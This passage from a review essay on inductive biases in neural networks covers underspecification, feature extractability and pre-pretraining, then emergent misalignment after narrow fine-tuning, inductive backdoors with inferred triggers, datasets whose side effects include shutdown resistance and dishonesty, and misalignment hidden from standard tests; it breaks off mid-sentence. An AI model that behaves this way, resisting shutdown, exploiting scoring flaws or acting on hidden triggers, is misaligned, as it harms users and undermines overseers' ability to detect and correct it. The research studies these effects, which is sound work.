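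Random connections also produce selectivity for things other than number. Sederberg and Nemenman (2019), in *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity*, simulated networks of brain-like cells with random wiring and fed them pulses at a low or a high rate. On average, about 36% of the cells responded differently to the two rates. A linear classifier reading the whole network could tell the rates apart with 69% to 86% accuracy, depending on the wiring. When they changed the rates from 8 and 16 pulses a second to 10 and 20, an average of 22% of cells gained or lost their selectivity. A random network mixes its inputs in many ways, and some mixtures will happen to track whatever property the experimenter has chosen. A selective unit, or a probe that works, is therefore weak evidence that training taught the network anything about that property. The experimenter needs to run the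 same test on an untrained network as a control, which researchers also do for sparse autoencoders.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared AlexNet with random weights to AlexNet trained on about 1.3 million photographs. Number-selective units made up 7.7% of units in the untrained networks and 5.7% in the trained ones, but they were more sharply tuned after training. Training made almost no difference to how well a linear probe could identify which of two pictures contained more dots. The probe was right 84.5% of the time on the untrained networks and 85.4% on the trained ones.

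A harder task separated the trained networks from the untrained ones. Cho and colleagues used pictures of black and white dots and trained a probe to pick the picture with the larger share of white dots. Sometimes share and count conflict. For example, three white dots out of four is a larger share than four out of six, but a smaller count. On these trials the probe scored 49.9% (chance) on the untrained networks and 60.6% on the trained ones. This modest gain concerns how well a probe can read proportion when count favours the other picture, not how well it can read number. On the trained networks, the probe scored 78.9% when share and count agreed, so it still had not fully separated the two.

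To explain the gain, Cho and colleagues identified the directions in activation space that vary with number and those that vary with proportion. In all twelve architectures, training on photographs increased the angle between the two sets of directions. They then edited the activations of trained networks to change that angle by up to 15 degrees either way. This hardly changed probe accuracy, but with a wider angle, deleting the directions for one quantity did less damage to the reading of the other. Two networks with equal probe accuracy can therefore differ in how much removing one quantity disturbs the other, which matters for anyone who hopes to delete an unwanted feature.

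One of their results doesn't fit the explanation well. A network trained on images of pure noise scored 72.5% on the conflict trials, better than the network trained on photographs, but only 52.3% when share and count agreed. Cho and colleagues do not explain this. The probe may have become biased the other way, towards pictures with fewer white dots. If so, a high score on conflict trials alone is not evidence of a good reading.

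Innate structure may also matter little after training. In 2023, *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations* tracked the spontaneous number units of a brain-inspired network as it was trained on number. In each layer, only 3% to 17% of the units that were selective before training still preferred the same number afterwards. Removing these units did not affect the network's performance, while removing all the others reduced it significantly.

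Comparisons between trained and untrained networks can depend heavily on the measure. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that an untrained network matches human brain activity in V1, the first cortical area for vision, better than a trained one does. According to *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), the ranking depends on how researchers normalise the data. With a linear readout fixed in advance, the untrained network matched V1 less well than the trained one in all eight subjects of a second dataset. Simple brightness and contrast measurements, without any network, matched V1 better than either one did.

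### Equal scores and different failures

The starting weights also affect what a network does after training, and ordinary tests can miss this effect. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data (data of the same kind as the training examples, but reserved for testing).

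One of their illustrations is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two adjustable numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a patient is infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

so early data can fix this difference but not β or D. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2.5 both give growth of 0.2 a day. The first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 6%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the value of D from which they started the fitting determined which forecast came out. The situation resembles the two-weight network, where the outputs fixed only the product ab. Here, though, the two solutions do give different outputs, and a tester could see the difference by asking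 for a later date.

D'Amour and colleagues tested a realistic case by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the same photographs with the same procedure. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines every random choice in training. They performed almost identically on held-out photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did little to predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

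Two copies also gave different answers, on average, for 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. They disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a more familiar failure, in which the training data favour a wrong rule. Copies trained on the same data should then all fail in the same way. Both kinds of failure may be present in their results. The 50 copies lost 56 points on average when the pictures were pixelated, far more than the differences between them, so most of the weakness was common to every copy and the seed determined only the rest. Testing one copy would have been enough to find out whether this architecture and dataset produce networks that cope with pixelated images, but not to choose the best of the 50.

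Pretraining on more data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues took a larger network pretrained on 300 million images and fine-tuned it 30 times from the same weights. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary photographs, again with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. The standard deviation on pixelated images was 0.8 points, a third of ResNet-50's, but on images with reduced contrast it was 1.9 points, more than twice ResNet-50's.

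The same thing happened with medical images. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about equally well on pictures from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data. Copies of a network for skin conditions varied in accuracy on one skin type by more than sampling noise would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues call that analysis exploratory.

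In their language experiment, they pretrained the language model BERT five times with different random seeds, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did this about equally well. The stress test checked, for many professions, whether a model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models but only 0.3 in others. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to this variation, so some of the models' reliance on gender was settled before fine-tuning began.

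Behavioural tests found all of these differences without access to the networks' internals, but only because the experimenters had thought of pixels, cameras and professions beforehand. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing explicitly for each behaviour a model must have in use, since a good held-out score does not guarantee it.

### When a feature is represented and when it is preferred

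Stress tests show which rule a network has already learned. Warstadt and colleagues tested which rule a network is disposed to learn next. They fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, on examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule was linguistic, such as "the main verb ends in -ing". The other was a surface rule that needs no grammar, such as "the sentence contains the word *the*".

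In a simplified version of the task, every training sentence labelled 1 resembles "Some boys were watching the dog" and every sentence labelled 0 resembles "Some boys watched a dog". In the test sentences, the linguistic and surface features no longer occur together. "Some boys were watching a dog" should be labelled 1 under the linguistic rule and 0 under the surface rule, and the labels are reversed for "Some boys watched the dog". The real sentences had more than one verb, so a model had to identify the main one. The test sentences also had different structures from the training sentences, which made it harder to succeed by memorising a pattern. Warstadt and colleagues combined four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks.

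They summarise the outcome in a linguistic bias score, which is the correlation between the model's answers and the answers that the linguistic rule would give. Suppose that the model gives a 1 to a share p of the test sentences that have only the linguistic feature, and to a share q of those that have only the surface feature. With equal numbers of each, the score is

(p − q) / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

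A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic rule (p = 1 and q = 0), −1 if it always follows the surface rule, and 0 if it treats both kinds of sentence alike.

A low score could also mean that the model cannot detect the linguistic feature. As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned each model on unambiguous examples of each feature separately, and discarded results for any feature the model failed to learn. In a third kind of experiment, which they call inoculation, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous examples with counterexamples that fit only the linguistic rule. If two models follow the surface rule after training on purely ambiguous data, the one that needs fewer counterexamples to switch to the linguistic rule has the weaker surface bias.

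They pretrained twelve models from scratch, three for each of four amounts of text, and added the public version of RoBERTa, which had seen roughly 30 billion words. Most models passed most of the controls, including those pretrained on only a million words. The exceptions were two grammatical features, on which models pretrained on less than 100 million words did poorly. The preference for linguistic rules came much later:

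| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples needed before linguistic rules began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 1%: the change was never complete |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | None in many tasks, though surface rules still often won |

Models could detect most of the features after training on a million words, but did not come to prefer them until they had trained on between one billion and 30 billion words. Someone who probed for grammatical features would have found them in nearly all of these models, and might have wrongly expected the models to use them.

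The preference also depended on which surface rule competed with the linguistic one. Most models used the linguistic rule rather than sentence length, even without counterexamples. Nearly all of them favoured a rule based on capital letters over any linguistic rule. The public RoBERTa model usually did not rely on the presence or absence of "the", even though this matched the labels perfectly. The models therefore do not seem to have one general bias towards grammar that grows at a steady rate.

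The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. The controls fine-tuned the whole model on thousands of sentences, so the model could have learned part of a feature during the control instead of during pretraining. The result for the step from one billion to 30 billion words also depends on a single model, which other researchers had trained on a wider range of texts. The result for the smaller amounts is more reliable because the experimenters controlled the data and had three models of each kind.

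The inductive bias probe, a more recent method, also relies on fine-tuning to expose what a model is disposed to learn.

### Predicting which feature a network will use

Fine-tuning a model thousands of times to find its inductive biases takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to predict them from the model's internals. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) started from two sets of findings that seemed to contradict each other. Probes could accurately extract much linguistic structure from pretrained language models. But after fine-tuning, the same kinds of model often failed on test sentences that required this structure, apparently because they relied on shortcuts.

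Both findings can be true if a feature's influence depends on how easily the model can extract it compared with competing features, and not just on whether it is present. Lovering and colleagues explain this influence by the feature's extractability after pretraining and the evidence for it in the fine-tuning data, which depends on how often the examples favour one rule over the other. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises the result as showing that these two factors together predict how much a feature influences the fine-tuned model's decisions.

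If the shortcut is much easier to extract than the structural feature, the model should need many counterexamples before it stops relying on the shortcut. If the two are about equally easy to extract, Lovering and colleagues write that the model "may need little or no explicit signal" to prefer the structural one. This fits how gradient descent works, because a feature that the later layers can already use reduces the loss after a small change in the weights. Once the loss is low, little gradient remains to move the network towards the other feature.

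The theory would also account for Warstadt and colleagues' results. Their counterexamples are evidence in Lovering's sense, and longer pretraining may reduce the need for counterexamples by making grammatical features as easy to extract as capital letters or the word "the". This is an inference from two separate sets of experiments, however, and the theory would have to explain why the models learned to ignore sentence length much earlier than capital letters.

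If the prediction holds generally, a tester could use a white-box measurement to forecast what a model is disposed to learn without training it. But the tester would have to know both candidate features in advance, and the evidence is correlational. Lovering states on the project's page that the work has not established that extractability causes the preference. An experiment could test this by making a feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, for example by training the model on sentence structure first, and then checking whether the feature gains influence as predicted.

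Language models now go through a great deal of reinforcement learning. The 2023 paper tested whether the same rule applies there and reports that reinforcement learning also favours the more extractable feature. When a reward fits two rules equally well, the model is therefore likely to learn the one that is already easier to extract from its representations, whichever the developer intended.

Such preferences can appear without any change to the weights. The same paper mentions earlier work in which GPT-3, given ambiguous examples in its prompt, showed a clear preference for rules about sentiment over rules about topic. A tester who cannot fine-tune a model could therefore still learn something about its biases, though the model may not generalise from prompt examples the same way it does from training.

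### Early training on artificial languages

All of this suggests that developers could give a model a useful bias on purpose by choosing what it learns first. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, tried a short extra stage of training before pretraining, which they call pre-pretraining. The data came from formal languages, sets of strings that follow an exact rule and have no meaning. They compared four:

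| Language | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | One type of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | Several types of bracket, properly nested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | Every bracket closes, but different types may cross |
| Copy | 123123 | The second half repeats the first |

Clauses can sit inside other clauses, a little like nested brackets, and crossing brackets resemble patterns in a few languages such as Swiss German. Hu and colleagues expected a formal language to help most if it had this kind of structure and if transformers could learn its rule well enough to apply it to longer strings than they had trained on. By their analysis, 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions.

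In models with 160 million weights, k-Shuffle Dyck worked best, and 500 training steps were enough. Longer training on brackets reduced the benefit and eventually did harm. The copying language did not reduce the loss on English text at any training length, and random strings increased it, so not every warm-up helps. Hu and colleagues also generated imitation strings that matched the frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples in k-Shuffle Dyck without following its rule. These helped less than k-Shuffle Dyck itself, which suggests that the model benefits from the rule.

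The results only partly support the two conditions. The runner-up, k-Dyck, fails the second condition but did better than 1-Dyck, which meets both. With only four languages, it is hard to say which of their properties matter.

Hu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a model of one billion weights. Without pre-pretraining, it reached a certain loss after 1.63 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). After brief initial training on k-Shuffle Dyck, it reached the same loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each token of brackets replaced about 17 tokens of English. At the same loss, the model that had started with brackets was also better on average at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the smaller models, however, results on a few kinds of grammatical test were worse after pre-pretraining.

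To find out how learning about brackets could help with English, the experimenters studied the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. After pre-pretraining, they searched for the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole model on English and disabled the other half. The remaining heads performed much better on English than random halves, and better than the disabled half. They did not match the complete network, so the model also uses some of the other heads for English. The test seems to have used only the smaller model.

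In the brain-inspired network, by contrast, the number units that kept their original tuning no longer mattered after training. The results may differ because the number units were by-products of random weights, whereas the attention heads had already learned to do something that English also requires. Behaviour built into the architecture can also survive retraining, because training changes the weights but not the layout of the computation.

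Pre-pretraining is also a clear experimental example of a latent disposition to learn. Straight after the bracket stage, the model has never seen English, so a test of its English would show nothing useful. The advantage appears only when the model trains on English and learns it faster than a model that started from random weights. The effect may not be as large in commercial models, because the longest run used 1.63 billion tokens, while developers now routinely pretrain on trillions. At that scale, a head start that saves half a billion tokens might be negligible.

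## Language models that change broadly after narrow fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues trained a model on brackets hoping to change how it would later learn English, but developers who fine-tune a language model on a narrow task usually hope its other behaviour will stay the same. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated human eradication. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

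The training examples fit at least two rules, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", so the model's answers to unrelated questions depend on its inductive bias.

Betley's group also trained a control copy of the model on nearly the same code, but presented the code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, as Nadaf (2026) describes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Insecure code alone is therefore not enough to produce the effect, and what the request implies about the assistant's intentions seems to matter.

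### How the choice of questions changes the rate

Betley's group used a second model to grade each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded garbled text. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers on 20% of samples over eight selected questions, but on only 6% over 48 pre-registered questions, which the group had fixed before running the test. Pooling the two sets and weighting every question equally gives 8%.

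The misalignment rate is an average over questions, and questions differ greatly in how often they lead to a harmful answer. In one model Nadaf tested, the rate was zero on some questions and nearly half on others.

Domingues and colleagues studied the effect of the question set more systematically. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested all 104 results on the original eight questions, on the full set of 56, and on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they measured the shift

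Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards. For example, a rise from 60% to 72% uses up 30% of the room that was left, so Δ is 0.3.

Scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average shift, but were a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a score of 0.00 on the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, and fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset also gave 0.00 but shifted deception by 0.31. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The deception figures need some care because the models already counted as deceptive on 46% to 70% of items before fine-tuning, and from that level a small rise gives a large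 Δ.

Twelve of the datasets had a matched control, with the same prompts but good answers, and the controls produced almost no shift. The shift also varied widely between models. With the same data and training settings, it averaged 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. This would fit the idea that the outcome depends on properties the models had before fine-tuning, but both extreme results may have simpler explanations. Ministral also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of capability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Domingues and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, and in Qwen3.8 those additions left part of the network untouched, which may have limited the shift. They also trained each combination only once.

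Small properties of the data can also mislead an experimenter. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once.

### Nineteenth-century answers and inferred triggers

The unexpected change need not be harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of nineteenth-century bird names that are no longer used. The model began to answer unrelated questions as if it were still the nineteenth century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said that the United States had 38 states. In another experiment, a model trained to name only Israeli dishes began to give pro-Israel answers to political questions.

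Someone checking these examples one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. The same is true of a more worrying dataset of personal details that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. After training on it, the model adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also produced conditional behaviour that no training example showed. They fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator character in the second film of that series. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, the opposite of what the fine-tuning had taught. The first film is set in 1984, and its Terminator, played by the same actor, is malevolent. Unlike the data in the 2024 experiment, which contained both the trigger and the insecure code it switched on, the fine-tuning data here contained neither the trigger nor the malevolent behaviour. The model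 must have learned the connection between them in pretraining. Since the fine-tuning data did not specify what the model should do in 1984, this result meets the condition for attributing a hidden behaviour to inductive bias.

Whether a model makes such a connection can depend on chance. In another experiment, the training prompts contained codes that stood for US presidents by number, and the model learned to act like the matching president. It also responded correctly to codes for presidents left out of the training data, but only with some random seeds. In the successful runs, accuracy on these presidents rose quickly from chance to 100% during the second pass through the data. The training loss showed no corresponding change, so a developer watching it would not have noticed the new ability.

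### Ordinary-looking datasets with side effects

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such datasets to test whether these experiments were curiosities that researchers found by trying odd data. They looked for small datasets that resemble ordinary fine-tuning data but cause one of eight behaviours elsewhere, including resistance to shutdown, threats to the user and nineteenth-century answers. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the rate of the intended behaviour when a stricter judge re-graded the outputs. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers with no connection to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

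The search used a model with only 1.7 billion weights. When Ye and colleagues trained five other models on the same datasets, 72% of the datasets increased the behaviour in all five. The side effects therefore seem to come largely from the data together with biases the models share. Effects that were harder to foresee transferred less often. The behaviour increased in all five models for 84% of the datasets whose effect three AI auditors had all predicted, and for 53% of those whose effect none of them had predicted.

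People are not good at predicting the effects either. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read datasets and guessed which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Most datasets caused more than one, so Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct, which raised the score for random guessing to 50%. The researchers scored 63% and a leading language model 86%. Both scores overstate predictive skill, because 67% of the datasets in the study increased resistance to shutdown, so giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%. When only the behaviour that the search had targeted counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The model therefore found information in the examples that the researchers mostly missed.

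Many of the effects are small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. All the datasets are synthetic and have about 150 examples, far fewer than commercial developers use. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case outside the laboratory, in which Anthropic reported that a business-skills dataset used to train its model Claude Opus 4.7 increased dishonesty after deployment.

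### Two explanations for the breadth

Nadaf sets out two explanations of emergent misalignment. In the first, called inference, the training examples are evidence about their author. A model predicts text better if it represents what kind of person is writing, because a person's carelessness or malice tends to appear on many subjects. Insecure code without a warning suggests a careless or malicious author, and fine-tuning makes the model write more like that author on every subject. If a security teacher has asked for the code, it no longer suggests malice, which would explain the control result.

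In the second explanation, accumulation, the broad change is a by-product. Each training step adjusts weights to reduce the loss on the narrow task. Some of those weights also affect other behaviour, so that behaviour changes too.

In both explanations, the tangent kernel links coding requests to questions about making money. They differ on whether the link depends on a shared representation of the author or is more or less accidental.

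Nadaf tried to decide between them using a 14-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and favours inference, mainly because of experiments on the model's activations. The behavioural evidence is weaker. If training examples are evidence about an author, bad advice on four subjects should be stronger evidence than the same amount on one. Nadaf trained one model on all four subjects together and made another by training on each subject separately and adding up the weight changes. Joint training raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than adding the changes did, as inference predicts. But the difference was −9.2 on a measure that also accounts for the probability of good answers. Graders judged 26.9% of the jointly trained model's answers to be misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for training on one subject. Chance could explain this difference (p = 0.15).

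Fine-tuning on a harmless mixture of four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers almost as much as fine-tuning on the harmful mixture did (115 against 128). Most of the increase therefore did not depend on harmful content. The harmful mixture still led to far more misaligned answers, 26.9% against 1.0%, so a small difference in log-probability can make a large difference to behaviour.

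Other results are hard to explain by inference alone. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed only the format of the training data, for example by turning bad medical advice into a short program that returns the same advice. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when the same content was presented as code rather than advice. The implied author is about equally reckless in both versions, but advice looks more like the test questions. However, a program may be weaker evidence of what its author believes, so the result does not rule inference out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment, but the most upvoted ones also caused some, and it is hard to see what bad author those could suggest.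 Fine-tuning of any kind may undo some of a model's earlier safety training, although the near-zero misalignment in Domingues and colleagues' controls shows that this does not always happen.

On this evidence, fine-tuning on bad content probably shifts a model towards writing like a different kind of author. The model also drifts more generally, in ways that neither explanation predicts in detail.

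### Why training finds the broad solution

Neither explanation says why the model doesn't simply learn to behave badly on the narrow task alone. Betley and colleagues put the question in Bayesian terms. Let D be the list of old bird names. A model that answers everything as if it were the nineteenth century gives D a high probability, but so does one that does this only when asked about birds. Bayes' rule gives

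P(broad | D) / P(narrow | D) = [P(D | broad) / P(D | narrow)] × [P(broad) / P(narrow)]

The first factor on the right is about 1, so the outcome depends on the second, the model's bias before fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues suggest that this bias comes from pretraining. GPT-4.1's pretraining data included many texts by nineteenth-century speakers and none by people who sound Victorian only when the subject is birds. They present this as an explanation after the fact and do not claim to be able to predict the effect of fine-tuning on a new dataset.

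In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary, that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one by their measures of efficiency and stability. A solution is more efficient if it fits the training data equally well with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if it holds up better when the weights are disturbed. An earlier result from Turner's group, cited by Betley and colleagues, illustrates the difference in efficiency. Among models trained on bad medical advice, those that were misaligned only on medicine needed a larger parameter norm (the overall size of the weight change) to reach the same training performance as broadly misaligned ones.

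A small calculation shows why gradient descent would then favour the broad solution. Suppose that two internal features can push a model towards bad medical advice. One stands for recklessness on any subject and has an activation of 2 on medical questions. The other stands for recklessness in medicine only and has an activation of 0.5. Training has to raise the output

2g + 0.5n

from 0 to 1, where the weights g and n start at 0. Using g alone takes a change of 0.5, while using n alone takes a change of 2. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its feature's activation, and ends with g at about 0.47 and n at about 0.12. The general feature then supplies 94% of the change on medical questions, and that part carries over to any other subject on which the feature is equally active. This is the pattern that Lovering and colleagues found in smaller models, where the more extractable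 feature won unless the data favoured its rival.

The narrow solution exists, but ordinary changes to the training procedure do not seem to produce it. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps over time, and found no run with clearly better behaviour at a similar training loss. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when training changes all of a model's weights, a behaviour's rate outside the training subject rises linearly with its rate inside it, on a suitably stretched scale. The slope for a given pair of subjects is roughly the same across model families and sizes. The usual adjustments and penalties move a model along this line, so they generally reduce the spread only by making the model learn the intended behaviour less well.

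Earlier training can change how broadly a model generalises from later examples. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), the experimenters gave a model a role, such as a competitor, through an instruction at the start of the prompt. They first trained it to continue ordinary web text in that role just as it would without any role, and then taught it a bad behaviour in the role. The preparatory training contained no bad behaviour, but in all nine conditions it made the behaviour taught later less confined to the role. For one behaviour, exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the measured gap fell from 34.6 points to 2.0.

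### When good examples hide the change

Developers can also add examples of good behaviour, which count against the broad solution in the same way as the counterexamples in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When instructed to write its answers in a programming template, it gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

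The good examples were ordinary conversations, and the bad ones were programming tasks. Neither set included ordinary questions in a programming format. On such questions, the model's misbehaviour was again broader than anything in the training data, so the format acted as an unintended trigger.

Training on good examples afterwards had a similar result. Models that first learned to write insecure code and then trained on up to 10,000 helpful conversations could pass the standard questions but still fail when the prompt contained hints of code. Dubiński and colleagues also retested the original control, in which the insecure code was presented as teaching material. GPT-4.1 trained on this data showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from the training prompts. The first experiments had found that the control reduced misalignment on the standard questions, but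 they had not tested questions with these cues.

### What each test could have detected

A behavioural test before fine-tuning would have found no misalignment. Nadaf sampled 400 answers to the eight standard questions from the original Qwen model, and none was misaligned. After training on insecure code, between 1.8% and 5.2% of answers were misaligned. Reading the training data beforehand would have helped a little, judging by the 63% researchers scored on Ye's datasets. Activations measured before fine-tuning can partly predict which questions will later produce bad answers.

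Tests on the narrow task could not have distinguished the broad solution from the narrow one, because both produce insecure code or old bird names on request. A model may therefore seem to have been trained successfully even if its behaviour on other tasks has changed seriously. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a better fit to the narrow data came with more misalignment on other questions.

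Broad tests after fine-tuning revealed the original effect, but they could have missed it with different questions or a different context. On one set of questions, eight open models trained on insecure code showed no misalignment. In another case, adding a programming template raised the rate of misaligned answers from almost nothing to more than 20%. Tests can also fail to identify the cause. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained on the teaching version of the code gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, more often than those trained on the insecure version. Someone who tested only the insecure model would have found a real change but might have blamed the bad intent of the examples, even though the harmless framing produced at least as much misalignment in this model.

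## Experiments that separate pretraining from later training

Domingues and colleagues' results suggested that the outcome of fine-tuning depends partly on the model it starts from. To find out how much, experimenters have to vary the starting model and the later training separately. Comparing finished commercial models does not help, because they usually differ in both.

### Swapping the instruction data

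Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) introduced cross-tuning, in which they took two pretrained models, each with its own instruction dataset, and fine-tuned each model separately on each dataset. If a behaviour comes from the instruction data, models tuned on the same dataset should behave alike. If it comes from pretraining, each model should keep its own pattern whichever dataset it is tuned on.

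They applied this to 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they used a control prompt to ask the model what percentage of a budget to allocate, and a second prompt that was the same except that they first asked whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1, and is positive if the model errs as people do.

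Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction-tuning datasets of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's original dataset was Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5's was Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks. One of the biases they measured was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the base models scored 0.04 (OLMo) and −0.03 (T5), neither significantly different from zero. After tuning on their original datasets, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. The two base models therefore differed in their disposition to acquire this bias, and testing them before instruction tuning would not have revealed the difference.

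Itzhak and colleagues trained every combination with three random seeds because random variation in fine-tuning could produce a misleading pattern. Some biases were near zero with one seed and large with another. Averaged over seeds, the bias scores correlated with those of the original instruction-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They interpret this as evidence of a stable pattern, but the OLMo correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variance.

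To compare whole patterns, they treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured which grouping of the points was tighter. On a measure that is 1 for well-separated groups and about 0 for overlapping ones, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Grouping by pretrained model separated the points best, but all three scores are low. Another of their measures, the Calinski–Harabasz index C, can be converted into the share of variation explained by a grouping, which for two groups and n models is C/(C + n − 2). For the 12 cross-tuned models, this gives about 22% for the pretrained model, 14% for the instruction data and 10% for random groups, so most of the variation between the models came from neither source alone.

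OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. Most of the fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and so may limit how far instruction data can change a model. LoRA is probably not the whole explanation, because versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned also grouped by pretrained model.

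### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning offers a more extreme test, because experimenters can remove all useful information from the reward. When developers train a model on mathematics, a program usually checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response receives an advantage

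A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The optimiser makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a coin toss decides every reward, right and wrong responses both have an average advantage of 0.

According to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, theory predicts that the speed of learning is proportional to

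J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers not rewarded)

For a coin toss, J = 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, and the theory predicts that the model will drift without learning.

In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues nevertheless reported large gains from random rewards in Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. Several other model families gained much less, and base Llama models got worse. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, ran a similar comparison on more kinds of task, including BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, and the Operation puzzles from a benchmark called KOR-Bench:

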